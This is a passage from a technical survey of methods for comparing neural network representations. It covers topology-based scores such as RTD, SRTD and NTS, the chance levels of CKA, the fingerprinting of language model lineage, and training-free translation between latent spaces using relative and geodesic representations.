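Wang and Hu's remedy uses a table that records, for each pair of inputs, the larger of the two models' distances. At a given scale, this table contains only the links that both models share. Trofimov and colleagues had already used it in 2023 for a variant that Wang and Hu call Max-RTD, which compares the shared links with those of one model. Symmetric RTD (SRTD) instead compares the shared links with the links that appear in either model. Swapping the models changes neither set of links, so a single barcode replaces the two directional ones.

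The three scores are related because the complexes are nested. The complex of shared links lies inside A's complex, which lies inside that of the minimum table. Max-RTD measures the step from the shared links to A, RTD measures the step from A to the minimum table, and SRTD measures both steps at once. The two steps do not always add up to the whole. Suppose A has a loop that the shared links lack and that B's links fill. The loop appears in one step and disappears in the next, so it counts towards both scores, but it leaves no trace when we compare the two ends directly. A long exact sequence for the three complexes shows that such features account for the entire discrepancy. In dimension 1,

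$$\text{Max-RTD}(A,B)+\text{RTD}(A,B)=\text{SRTD}(A,B)+\ell_A$$

where $\ell_A$ is the total length of scale over which loops of this kind exist. In the cluster test, the discrepancy was at most about 3%.

The relation also explains why RTD can differ so much between directions. SRTD is the same both ways, so if RTD is larger in one direction, Max-RTD must be smaller there by nearly the same amount. With two clusters, the difference between directions was 13.1 for RTD and −12.4 for Max-RTD.

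When only clusters are counted, SRTD-lite exactly equals the sum of Max-RTD-lite and RTD-lite, because links can merge clusters but never separate them. SRTD-lite is the length of the maximum table's tree minus the length of the minimum table's tree. In the running example, these lengths are 8 and 4, so SRTD-lite is 4, and Max-RTD-lite and RTD-lite are 2 each.

Wang and Hu also state, as a corollary, that Max-RTD-lite ≥ SRTD-lite ≥ RTD-lite. This contradicts their own definitions, which average over the two directions to get the two-way versions of Max-RTD-lite and RTD-lite. SRTD-lite is then the sum of the other two, so it can't be smaller than Max-RTD-lite unless RTD-lite is negative. The running example also violates the stated order.

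| Score | Directions averaged | Directions added |
|---|---|---|
| Max-RTD-lite | 2 | 4 |
| SRTD-lite | 4 | 4 |
| RTD-lite | 2 | 4 |

The order holds if we add the two directions instead of averaging them, because SRTD-lite then lies exactly halfway between the other two. Wang and Hu may have drawn their plots this way, since their SRTD-lite curve runs midway between the others. They prove that the total length of the trees of the maximum and minimum tables is at least that of the trees of A and B, so Max-RTD-lite is at least as large as RTD-lite whether we add or average.

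SRTD and SRTD-lite both rose with the number of clusters. For SRTD-lite, this may again be because the clusters became sparser. Within clusters, the maximum table keeps the larger distances of the original cloud, so its tree lengthens faster than the minimum table's as the clusters become sparser. If so, sparser clusters explain both RTD-lite's failure and SRTD-lite's success, and the test is weak evidence that either responds to the number of clusters itself.

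### RTD as a training loss

Both ends of every bar are entries in a distance table, so RTD changes predictably when those distances change slightly, and a network can be trained to reduce it. Trofimov and colleagues added RTD to the loss of an autoencoder so that the compressed vectors would keep the topology of the original data. Tulchinskii and colleagues compressed pictures of clothing to 16 dimensions and measured the correlation between original and compressed distances, which was 0.879 with a plain autoencoder, 0.933 with RTD-lite and 0.960 with RTD. Wang and Hu obtained similar quality with RTD and SRTD on the same dataset, but training took 7,209 seconds with RTD and 3,494 with SRTD. *Topology-Aware CLIP Few-Shot Learning* (2025) uses RTD as a loss term in training CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

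### Reading individual bars

A cross-barcode also shows which inputs the models treat differently, because each bar in the lite versions begins with a link between two particular inputs. Wang and Hu used this to compare language models on 1,000 questions with answers, taking the last token's vector in the sixth layer. When they compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longest bar had length 0.602. It came from two questions about which relatives people may not marry, one for Canada and one for the UK, both with the answer "Parents or grandparents". The next longest came from questions about the bell-ringer of Notre Dame and about whom Leonardo DiCaprio is dating, both with the answer "I have no comment". One model connects the entries in each pair much earlier than the other does. Since the questions in the second pair have little in common, a plausible reason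 is that one model's last-token vector depends more on the wording of the answer. Changing the answers while keeping the questions fixed would test this.

Reading the bars this way is more useful for interpretability than looking at the total, which a few bars can dominate. On another dataset, Wang and Hu found that a single bar made up most of the RTD-lite score between two language models, so the score mainly reflected one pair of inputs rather than the models as a whole. They therefore use the bars for diagnosis and a score based on the order of mergers for overall comparisons.

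## Merge order as a similarity score, and the families of language models

Totals of bar lengths, such as RTD-lite and SRTD-lite, grow with the number of inputs, and a few long bars can dominate them. They also depend on the scale of the distances. Dividing each distance table by its 90th percentile corrects for a uniform difference in scale, but two tables with the same 90th percentile can still have very different short distances. This matters because a spanning tree consists mostly of short distances.

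Totals can therefore rank pairs of models in an unexpected order. On 1,000 questions with answers, Wang and Hu found an SRTD-lite of 80 between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled DeepSeek version, which DeepSeek made by training the Qwen model further on answers written by its larger model R1. The total was only 47 between InternLM2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which two organisations trained separately. The Qwen model and its distilled version must differ by a small amount on a great many inputs, because the three longest bars in their comparison add up to less than 1.8, about 2% of the total. Wang and Hu instead attribute such skewed totals to a few long bars.

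Wang and Hu's alternative, normalized topological similarity (NTS), ignores how long the bars are and compares the order in which clusters merge.

### Merge times and the two forms of the score

The merge time of two inputs is the smallest scale at which they belong to the same cluster. It equals the longest link on the path between them in the minimum spanning tree $T_w$:

$$m_w(i,j)=\max_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{path}_{T_w}(i,j)} w_e$$

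In model A of the running example, a and d are 6 apart, but their merge time is 3 because the longest link on the path a–b–c–d has length 3.

To compute NTS, we build the spanning tree of each model and take the set $C$ of all links that occur in at least one of the two trees. Each link in $C$ is a pair of inputs, so we can look up a value for it in both models, even if only one model's tree contains it. NTS is Spearman's rank correlation $\rho_S$ between the two lists of values. The edge form, NTS-E, uses the distance between the two inputs, and the merge-time form, NTS-M, uses their merge time:

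$$\text{NTS-E}=\rho_S\bigl((w_e)_{e\in C},\,(w'_e)_{e\in C}\bigr)\qquad \text{NTS-M}=\rho_S\bigl((m_w(e))_{e\in C},\,(m_{w'}(e))_{e\in C}\bigr)$$

The idea comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA), but RSA uses every pair of inputs. For 1,000 inputs, NTS uses at most 1,998 of the 499,500 pairs.

Models A and B have the same three links in their trees, so $C$ contains only those three. Each link is the whole path between its ends, so its merge time equals its length, and the two forms of NTS agree.

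| Link | Length in A | Rank in A | Length in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| b–c | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| c–d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ranks 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 are exactly opposite, so NTS is −1. A copy of model A stretched in the middle, with a, b, c and d at 0, 1, 31 and 33, has links of lengths 1, 30 and 2. These have the same ranks as in A, so NTS between A and the copy is 1. Linear CKA is 0.87 for A and B, and 0.92 for A and the stretched copy. CKA hardly distinguishes a change of grouping from a change of spacing, while NTS gives them the lowest and highest possible scores. With only three links, though, NTS can take only a few values and reaches the extremes easily.

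### What a perfect score means

Wang and Hu prove two theorems, both assuming that the values in each list are not all equal. The first is that NTS-M equals 1 exactly when the merge times of the pairs in $C$ come in the same order in both models, ties included. Because $C$ contains both trees, and each tree determines all the merge times in its model, the order must then agree for all other pairs of inputs too, so the same clusters form in the same sequence.

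The second theorem is that NTS-E = 1 implies NTS-M = 1, but the converse does not hold. If the distances in $C$ have the same order in both models, Kruskal's procedure adds the links in the same order and produces the same tree. The longest link on each path is then the same in both models.

A triangle shows why the reverse fails. Let the distances x–y, y–z and x–z be 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 2, 4 and 3 in the other. In both models x joins y at scale 2 and z joins them at 3, so NTS-M is 1. But z joins through y in the first model and through x in the second, and NTS-E is only 0.5. (The four-point example that Wang and Hu print for this purpose doesn't work. On their numbers, one pair merges first in one model and last in the other.)

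Representations can get a perfect score and still differ a lot in shape. Two clusters might be far apart in one model and barely distinct in the other, as long as they merge last in both. The score also doesn't measure loops or voids. If we cut a ring of unevenly spaced points at its widest gap and straighten it into a line, the spanning tree keeps all its links and their lengths, so both forms of NTS are 1 even though the loop is gone. Another problem is that ranking gives tiny differences in length as much weight as large ones. If most links in a tree have nearly the same length, as they tend to in high-dimensional clouds, a little noise can reorder them and lower the score.

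### Scores and the number of inputs

NTS lies between −1 and 1, and Wang and Hu argue that this makes it consistent across datasets of different sizes. Linear CKA also has a fixed range, but its value depends strongly on the number of inputs. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated clouds of 200 random points in 8,192 dimensions and got a CKA of 0.976. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each cloud's table of dot products has large values on the diagonal and values close to zero elsewhere, which makes the two tables look alike. A corrected estimate of CKA gave 0.001.

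Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the general formula. If we shuffle which input goes with which, the average CKA over $m$ inputs is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{m-1}$$

where PR, the participation ratio, measures the effective number of dimensions over which a cloud spreads. For the random clouds above, each PR is about 194, and dividing by 199 gives 0.976 again.

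The formula is also relevant to the correction for chance that largely removed the upward trend in CKA among more capable models. That correction took the best score over all pairs of layers and subtracted a threshold computed from shuffled inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold tends to be set by the layers with the most effective dimensions, whose chance level can rise faster than the score as models grow. For LLaMA-1, an early family of language models from Meta, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

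NTS also has a nonzero chance level. When the inputs are shuffled, the two spanning trees share only about two links, so nearly every pair in $C$ is close in one model and an ordinary distance apart in the other, which lowers the correlation. If every tree link is shorter than the ordinary distances, half the pairs rank low in the first model and high in the second, the other half do the reverse, and NTS-E is about −0.75. A score of 0 can therefore indicate considerable agreement. The chance level of NTS hardly changes with the number of inputs, unlike that of plain CKA.

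However, what NTS measures changes with the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that a spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half the tree. As the number of inputs grows, nearest neighbours get closer, so NTS compares finer differences. The two models might place the same broad topics close together but differ in which of two paraphrases is closer to a given input. Shi and colleagues show this effect in counts of shared neighbours, which can fall on a larger dataset even when the models are unchanged. The same should apply to NTS, so scores from 1,000 and 5,000 inputs need not be comparable. Wang and Hu varied the number of inputs from 5,000 to 30,000, but only to time the computation. NTS-E was faster than RTD-lite and SRTD-lite.

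In Shi and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models, about 88% of the tree links that two models shared were nearest-neighbour links. This also weakens the idea that NTS describes a global "backbone". Computing the same rank correlation on the nearest-neighbour links alone would show how much the rest of the tree contributes.

### The layers of an image classifier

Wang and Hu tested the scores on ten copies of a small convolutional network with eight layers, trained from different random starts to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. Every copy was more than 89% accurate. They compared each layer of one copy with each layer of another on 5,000 test images and averaged the results over all 45 pairs of copies.

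Under both forms of NTS, as well as CKA and RSA, neighbouring layers were the most similar, and similarity fell steadily with the difference in depth. SRTD-lite did not show this pattern, and in places it rated the first layer as closer to the eighth than the fourth was. Wang and Hu attribute this to the lack of a proper normalization. The result need not conflict with the 98% accuracy that Tulchinskii and colleagues found for RTD-lite in matching layers across copies, because matching only requires the score to be lowest for the corresponding layer, even if the other layers are in the wrong order.

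At the end of the network, a pooling step replaces each filter's responses across the image with their average. NTS and SRTD-lite showed a sharp break there, but CKA and RSA changed little. Wang and Hu interpret the break as a shift from extracting local features to summarising the whole image, which geometric measures miss.

The break is real in that pooling changes which images are close neighbours, but it is less clear whether this matters to the network's function. The final classifier receives only the averages, so whatever pooling discards could not have affected the output. CKA may change little because it depends mostly on the directions of largest variance, and the differences between classes survive pooling. One could check by training a simple classifier on the representation before and after pooling. If both versions supported the same predictions, the break would reflect a loss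 of detail that the network never used for its decision.

### Seventeen language models

For language models, Wang and Hu adapted the procedure of REEF, a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues for detecting whether one model derives from another. They gave each model 1,000 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and did the same with ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. They recorded the last token's vector at every layer.

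Wang and Hu first compared the layers of each model with one another. With NTS, the heatmaps looked alike within each of four families (Qwen, InternLM, Baichuan and Llama). With CKA, only the InternLM models showed a consistent pattern. The Llama heatmaps showed uniformly high similarity, and those of Qwen and Baichuan changed with fine-tuning. They judged these resemblances by eye.

They then compared 17 models at the sixth layer, using TruthfulQA. CKA was above 0.8 for most pairs that did not involve a Llama model, which made the families hard to tell apart. NTS scores were also high across families but more spread out. In the most striking case, the distilled DeepSeek model had surprisingly low CKA similarity to the Qwen2.5 family but high NTS-E similarity. Wang and Hu infer that distillation changed the geometry of the representation but left its merge order largely intact, and that NTS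 could be a reliable way to trace the genealogy of language models.

### Does merge order reveal lineage?

The DeepSeek result fits the SRTD-lite total of 80, which also indicates many small changes in distance. But it comes from one model, and several choices in the experiment favour a clear result. Wang and Hu chose the sixth layer because it separated the models best. They show heatmaps for three other layers, but a fair test of a lineage detector would choose the layer and a threshold using some models, then count the errors on others.

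They also rescaled the features before computing NTS, apparently to give each neuron the same spread across inputs. Without this step, the scores were unexpectedly low, especially for Llama. The rescaling stretches the cloud along the neuron axes, so rotating the original vectors can now change the score. It may also favor related models, because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's neurons and the rescaling treats corresponding axes similarly. The neurons of separately trained models don't correspond. Wang and Hu describe the step only for NTS. Applying it before CKA too would show how much of NTS's advantage comes from merge order.

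The last token's vector may also depend largely on the wording of the answer, as some of the longest bars suggested. Models in a family usually split text into tokens the same way, which could make their early layers similar without any deeper resemblance.

"Family" can mean models from one company or models that share a lineage. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) defines lineage as derivation from another model's weights, by further training or other modification, rather than training from scratch. Two models from one company can lack this relation and still resemble each other because they learned from similar data, so Tang and colleagues count Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as unrelated. On 200 TruthfulQA inputs, the corrected CKA between these two was 0.798, the highest score among seven models counted as unrelated. The lowest was 0.61 and the average was 0.69. When Tang and colleagues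 replaced all the weights with random values, the average was still 0.46. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture and the inputs, and training adds to it even without shared ancestry. NTS needs the same two controls, unrelated trained models and random weights, before a high score can count as evidence of descent.

Tang and colleagues also tested six fingerprinting methods on 56 models from seven families, with a similarity of 0.5 as the threshold for calling two models related.

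| Method | What it compares | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | combinations of weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | activations, with CKA | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | responses along concept directions | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | changes in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | how far each layer moves the activations | 100% | 100% |

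REEF detected every related pair, including distilled models, so CKA does not generally miss distillation the way it did in Wang and Hu's example. The problem is that REEF also flags unrelated pairs as related. A higher threshold would remove some of these false positives, but not all, because the scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap. In a smaller test with the corrected CKA, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

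Weights separated the unrelated models far better than activations did, but pruning, which deletes parts of a network, almost erased the PCS similarity between a Llama model and its descendants. TrFP is Tang and colleagues' own method, and its perfect result needs independent confirmation, because AttnDiff looked worse when others tested it. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.16 for eight unrelated models, but Tang and colleagues measured 0.75 on their larger collection. They did not test NTS, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

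Even a reliable lineage detector would provide little information about mechanism. A fine-tuned model can keep most of its parent's merge order and still behave differently, since a small change in a few directions may alter its answers. Two models with no common ancestor can also learn the same method for a task. For interpretability, a high NTS between parent and offspring is at most a reason to try explanations of the parent on the offspring first. Researchers could test whether NTS is useful for this by training probes (simple classifiers that read a property from the activations) on one model and checking whether their accuracy on its relatives falls as NTS falls.

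## Translating between latent spaces with distances measured along the data

A similarity score doesn't provide a way to use one model's vectors in another. Translating between the two latent spaces, the spaces that contain the models' internal vectors, is a stricter test, and researchers check it in two ways. In retrieval, they take an input's vector from one model and try to pick out the same input among the second model's vectors. In stitching, they connect the first part of one network to the last part of another and measure how well the combined network does its task. If $f$ is the front part and $g$ the back part, the stitched network is

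$$h=g\circ T\circ f$$

where $T$ converts the vectors that leave $f$ into vectors that $g$ can use, as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) sets out. Researchers usually train $T$, but a translation that needs no training gives clearer evidence that the two spaces were already alike.

### Describing points by their anchors

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replaced each model's coordinates with similarities to a shared set of inputs, called anchors. If $e_x$ is the vector of input $x$ and $a_1,\dots,a_k$ are the anchors, the relative representation of $x$ is

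$$r(x)=\bigl(\cos(e_x,e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x,e_{a_k})\bigr)$$

This vector has $k$ entries in every model, however many neurons the model has. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a latent space leaves the angles unchanged, so two models that differ only in these ways give identical relative representations. Shifting the space changes the angles, but many networks centre their vectors.

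Moschella and colleagues first tested retrieval on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, with 300 anchors and about 20,000 shared words. Each word scored 1 if its correct match was listed first, ½ if it was second, and so on. The average of these scores, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. Retrieval succeeded even though the local structure differed considerably, as a word's ten nearest neighbours in the two spaces had only about half their members in common.

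For stitching, they trained autoencoders on relative representations, then joined the encoder from one run to the decoder from another without further training. The table shows the average reconstruction error over four image datasets, in thousandths.

| Vectors | Decoder from the same run | Decoder from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| Relative | 2.78 | 8.16 |

Moschella and colleagues report that stitching improves by up to two orders of magnitude. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) gives a more accurate figure of 5 to 35 times. The translation is good but not exact, since switching decoders still roughly triples the error.

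The method also worked across languages. A classifier trained to tell good from bad Amazon reviews in English scored 82.8 out of 100 on vectors from a Spanish encoder, using translated reviews as anchors. It scored 90.1 with its own English encoder and 43.7 on the Spanish encoder's ordinary vectors. With a Japanese encoder, it reached only 65.7.

Relative representations work less well when two spaces differ by more than a rotation and a rescaling. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but stretching the second axis by a factor of three lowers it to 0.32. *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) adds a normalization that removes the effects of uneven stretching and of reordering the neurons, which improved stitching on a language task. The normalization doesn't help when one space is a bent version of the other.

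### Lengths that survive bending

*Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) keeps the anchors but replaces the cosine with a distance measured through the decoder. The method assumes that models trained on similar data learn the same underlying surface and differ only in the coordinates they assign to it.

Let $D$ be a decoder, and let $J(z)$ be the matrix of its partial derivatives at the latent vector $z$. A small step $dz$ changes the output by $J(z)\,dz$. The pullback metric defines the length of the step as the length of this change in output:

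$$\lVert dz\rVert_{\text{pullback}}^2=dz^{\mathsf T}J(z)^{\mathsf T}J(z)\,dz$$

Adding up the steps along a path $\gamma$ gives

$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\bigl\lVert J(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)\bigr\rVert\,dt$$

which is simply the length of the path after decoding. The geodesic distance between two latent vectors is the length of the shortest path between them.

This distance stays the same under a change of coordinates. Suppose a second model stores $T(z)$ wherever the first stores $z$, and its decoder undoes $T$ before producing the output. The path $\gamma$ becomes $T\circ\gamma$, which decodes to the same outputs and so has the same length. Every path in one space therefore has a counterpart of equal length in the other, so the shortest lengths agree, even if $T$ stretches and bends the space. *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) proves that geodesic distances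 don't depend on which decoder we use, provided the decoders span the same surface.

For example, let the outputs lie on a semicircle of radius 1, with P at the start, Q in the middle and R at the end. Model 1 stores the number of quarter turns $u$, so its codes for P, Q and R are 0, 1 and 2. Model 2 stores $u(u+1)/2$, which gives 0, 1 and 3.

| Pair | Distance between codes, model 1 | Distance between codes, model 2 | Length along the arc, both models |
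|---|---|---|---|
| P–Q | 1 | 1 | 1.57 |
| Q–R | 1 | 2 | 1.57 |
| P–R | 2 | 3 | 3.14 |

In model 2's codes, Q is nearer to P than to R. Along the arc it is halfway between them in both models.

Finding the shortest path in a space with many dimensions is slow, so Yu and colleagues use the straight segment between the two latent vectors instead. They divide it into $N$ steps, decode the points $\gamma_0,\dots,\gamma_N$ and add up the distances between successive outputs:

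$$L\approx\sum_{j=1}^{N}\bigl\lVert D(\gamma_j)-D(\gamma_{j-1})\bigr\rVert$$

With two steps, the estimated distance from P to R is 2.83 in model 1 and 2.75 in model 2. With eight steps, the estimates are 3.12 and 3.11, close to the true distance of 3.14.

The example is easy because its codes are one-dimensional, so the segment is the only direct route. In more dimensions, a $T$ that bends the space turns a straight segment in one model into a curve in the other, so the two models' straight segments decode to different paths. Yu and colleagues list invariance as an advantage of their approximation, but they prove it only for one path written in two coordinate systems. Lengths of straight segments agree exactly only if $T$ is linear, apart from a shift.

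They are still roughly equal if the straight segment is close to the shortest path in both models. Yu and colleagues checked this on 100 images in each of two autoencoders. The order of the image pairs by straight-line value was almost the same as by true geodesic value, with a rank correlation of at least 0.99.

The shortest path can also leave the data. Suppose a third model stores P, Q and R as points on a semicircle in a two-dimensional latent space, and its decoder outputs the latent code unchanged. The shortest path from P to R is then a straight line of length 2, instead of 3.14 along the semicircle. This decoder can produce every point of the plane, so it doesn't span the same surface as the other two, and the theorem doesn't apply.

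### Retrieval and stitching with path lengths

Yu and colleagues first trained pairs of autoencoders from different random starts on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. They then used the anchors to match 10,000 test images between the two models. Path lengths did better than cosine-based relative representations and than linear or orthogonal maps fitted to the anchors. In a timing experiment, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.35 with 5 anchors, 0.84 with 10 and 0.998 with 50.

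The advantage over the fitted linear map is partly due to the small number of anchors. The latent spaces had 128 dimensions, so fewer than 128 anchors can't determine a linear map between them.

To stitch two models together, Yu and colleagues used five anchors to match all the test images, fitted a linear map to the matched pairs, and passed the mapped latent vectors to the other model's decoder. The reconstructions looked almost perfect, while the baselines' were poor. But if a linear map can translate between these autoencoders, their latent spaces can't be strongly bent relative to each other. The advantage over cosines may therefore come from handling uneven stretching, which would make this a weaker test of the method than the theory suggests.

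They then applied the method to four pretrained vision models: ResNet-50, two vision transformers and DINOv2. These models have no decoder, so Yu and colleagues trained small networks, called heads, on the models' final vectors and measured distances in the heads' outputs. One type of head predicts an image's class, and they measured distances between either its raw class scores or its class probabilities. Another, called Diet, learns to recognise each individual image, even in altered copies. The researchers used 1,000 anchors for ImageNet and 500 for the other datasets. The mean reciprocal ranks, averaged over pairs of different models, were as follows.

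| Distance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.129 | 0.166 | 0.221 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| Class scores | 0.047 | 0.112 | 0.412 | 0.280 | 0.025 |
| Class probabilities | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.211 | 0.034 |
| Individual images (Diet) | 0.387 | 0.445 | 0.566 | 0.523 | 0.314 |

For stitching, they trained a classifier on one model's relative representations and tested it on another's. The average accuracies were these.

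| Distance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.907 | 0.775 | 0.549 | 0.531 | 0.384 |
| Class scores | 0.955 | 0.874 | 0.501 | 0.595 | 0.590 |
| Class probabilities | 0.959 | 0.894 | 0.623 | 0.729 | 0.625 |
| Individual images (Diet) | 0.915 | 0.775 | 0.479 | 0.559 | 0.416 |

These accuracies include each model paired with itself, which makes translation look better than it is. Yu and colleagues give results for each pair on the bird dataset, and leaving out the self-pairs lowers the average accuracy from 0.53 to 0.47 for cosines, from 0.60 to 0.54 for class scores and from 0.56 to 0.50 for Diet. Stitching can also work much better in one direction than the other. In the same results, the cosine version reached 0.44 in one direction between ResNet-50 and DINOv2 and 0.22 in the other. A symmetric score such as centered kernel alignment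 (CKA) can't show this difference.

Measuring distance with class probabilities gave the highest stitching accuracy on all five datasets but the lowest retrieval score on three of them. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because well-trained classifiers place all images of a class at nearly the same point, which makes classes easy to match between models but individual images hard to match.

The heads also complicate the comparison with cosines. A head that predicts classes has already learned the task from labels, so the stitched classifier may succeed mostly by using the first model's predicted class, even if the original latent spaces are not very similar. Diet uses no class labels, but its training took up to 53 minutes per model on the bird dataset, and the cosine baseline had no such training.

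It is also unclear how much the path contributes. Yu and colleagues found that the number of steps made little difference, though using several seemed to help. With a single step, the path length is just the distance between the two decoded outputs. Most of the improvement may therefore come from comparing the heads' outputs instead of the original vectors. Computing cosines between the heads' outputs would test this. It would also be much faster, since the path lengths for 500 anchors on the bird dataset took 21 seconds to compute, compared with 0.2 seconds for cosines of the original vectors.

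### The topological condition on translation

A translation that loses no information and keeps nearby points close in both directions must be a homeomorphism, which is a continuous map with a continuous inverse. A homeomorphism exists between two spaces only if they have the same numbers of clusters, loops and voids. If one model stores the direction of a face on a ring and another stores it on a line segment, no such translation is possible, because any continuous map from the ring to the segment sends at least two directions to the same point.

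Two spaces can have equal counts without being homeomorphic. A line segment and a filled disc each have one piece, no loops and no voids. But removing a point from the middle of the segment splits it in two, while removing a point from the disc never does, so they aren't homeomorphic.

Two latent spaces can have the same shape and still have no continuous translation that maps each input's representation in one model to its representation in the other. Suppose two models each store the ring of directions as a line segment, with model 1 cutting the ring at 0° and model 2 cutting it at 180°. The directions 179° and 181° are neighbours in model 1 but lie at opposite ends of the segment in model 2, so the translation from model 1 to model 2 has to jump between them.

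Such cuts occur when a latent space is too small for the data. Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, point out that a perfect autoencoder requires the data to be homeomorphic to a subset of the latent space. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) concludes that the encoder must otherwise be discontinuous. A network made of continuous functions can't be discontinuous, so it makes errors instead. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) explains that some part of a ring will always be badly reconstructed from a one-dimensional code.

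The affected part can be very small, though. Kvalheim and Sontag prove that autoencoders can work with only small errors despite these obstructions, and *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) shows that perfect reconstruction is possible on arbitrarily large parts of the data. Two models with different topology can therefore be stitched with a low average error. Finding the mismatch would require looking at where the errors occur. If they cluster around one direction of the face, a cut is a likely cause.

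The condition is also hard to apply to data. It concerns the continuous spaces that the inputs are drawn from, while any two clouds of 1,000 separate points are homeomorphic. Persistent homology can estimate which loops belong to the underlying space, but a large bottleneck or PRESTO distance doesn't rule out a translation, since one model's loop may be a stretched copy of the other's. A loop that clearly persists in one model and is clearly absent from the other is better evidence against a translation, provided both clouds sample the space densely enough.

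### Matching by topology alone

All the methods above need some inputs that we know correspond. Matching the topology of the two latent spaces might remove this need. One would build autoencoders from reversible layers that preserve volume, then find the regions of each latent space where the data are denser than some threshold. As the threshold rises, a region can split into several, so the regions form a tree, like a merge tree with density in place of distance. Matching the two models' trees would identify corresponding regions, from which one could derive a map between the spaces.

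Preserving volume matters here because stretching a space lowers the density of the data. Without this restriction, two models of the same data could have different trees.

But two identical trees don't determine a translation. If cats and trucks form branches of the same shape, the trees don't tell us which branch in one space matches which in the other. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance has the same ambiguity. Points within a branch can also move a great deal without changing the tree. For example, rotating a round cluster moves almost every point in it but preserves its density regions.

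Such autoencoders are also difficult to train. To find the regions, we need to know the density of the latent vectors. The simplest way is to push the vectors towards a fixed distribution, such as a normal distribution, but this has a single peak, so its tree has no branches to match. The method needs a distribution flexible enough to take on the topology of the data and simple enough that we can calculate its density.

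The idea is more promising as a way to find anchors. If the translation is close to a linear map plus a shift, it sends the centre of each region to the centre of the matching region. In $d$ dimensions, $d+1$ matched centres determine the map, unless they all lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace. One could then use a few known pairs of inputs to check whether the trees had been matched correctly. This is only a plan so far, and relative representations are more practical whenever both models can receive the same inputs.

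### Usable information and shared computation

Successful stitching shows that the back part of one network can use the information in the other's vectors. But the back part receives only the vectors, so the result depends little on how the front part computed them. For example, one network might recognise cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. On ordinary photographs, both produce vectors that separate cows from other animals, so the stitched network classifies the photographs correctly, even though the two original networks would treat a cow on a beach differently.

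A trained stitching map makes the result even harder to interpret. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train one. Direct matching makes the translated vectors as close as possible to the second model's own vectors, while task loss matching makes the stitched network perform as well as possible. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues that task loss matching can be very misleading. Task loss matching rated some layers as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself, probably because the map learns to produce vectors that are unlike any the back part normally receives but happen to give good answers.

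*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights as a control. Any accuracy the stitched model achieves then comes from training the map, because the front network has learned nothing.

Interpretability researchers would like a translation to carry concepts from one model to another. *Translating between Latent Spaces*, a 2022 post from a research training programme, gives a formula for this. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the functions that turn inputs into the two models' latent vectors, and let $c_1$ read a concept, such as the height of a shoe, from the first model's vectors. If $M_2$ is invertible, the function that reads the same concept from the second model is

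$$c_2=c_1\circ M_1\circ M_2^{-1}$$

The post acknowledges that invertibility is a strong assumption, since it means the second model discards nothing. It is enough that the second model never gives the same vector to two inputs that differ in the concept, which is a weaker condition.

But $c_2$ only shows that shoe height can be read from the second model, which may never use it. To test whether it does, one could increase the height in the first model's vector, translate the result and run the rest of the second network on it. If the output changes just as it does when the input is a taller shoe, the second network uses the translated information as it uses its own. The two networks could still compute the height differently, and ruling that out would require knowing the mechanism in each.

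## Training a network so that its features mirror its data

An interleaving can also connect two point clouds from the same network. In work presented at ICML 2026, Gaukstad and colleagues compare a network's samples with its features and train the network to give both the same shape, aiming to make the features easier to interpret. If the images in a dataset form a ring, the features should form a ring too, and each feature should respond to one part of the ring.

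### Two clouds from one table

The activations of one layer form a table with a row for each sample (an input) and a column for each feature (a neuron). All the comparisons so far have used the rows as a point cloud. The columns form a second cloud, in which a feature's coordinates are its responses to each sample, so two features are close together if they respond to the same samples with similar strength. The two clouds have different dimensions and usually different shapes.

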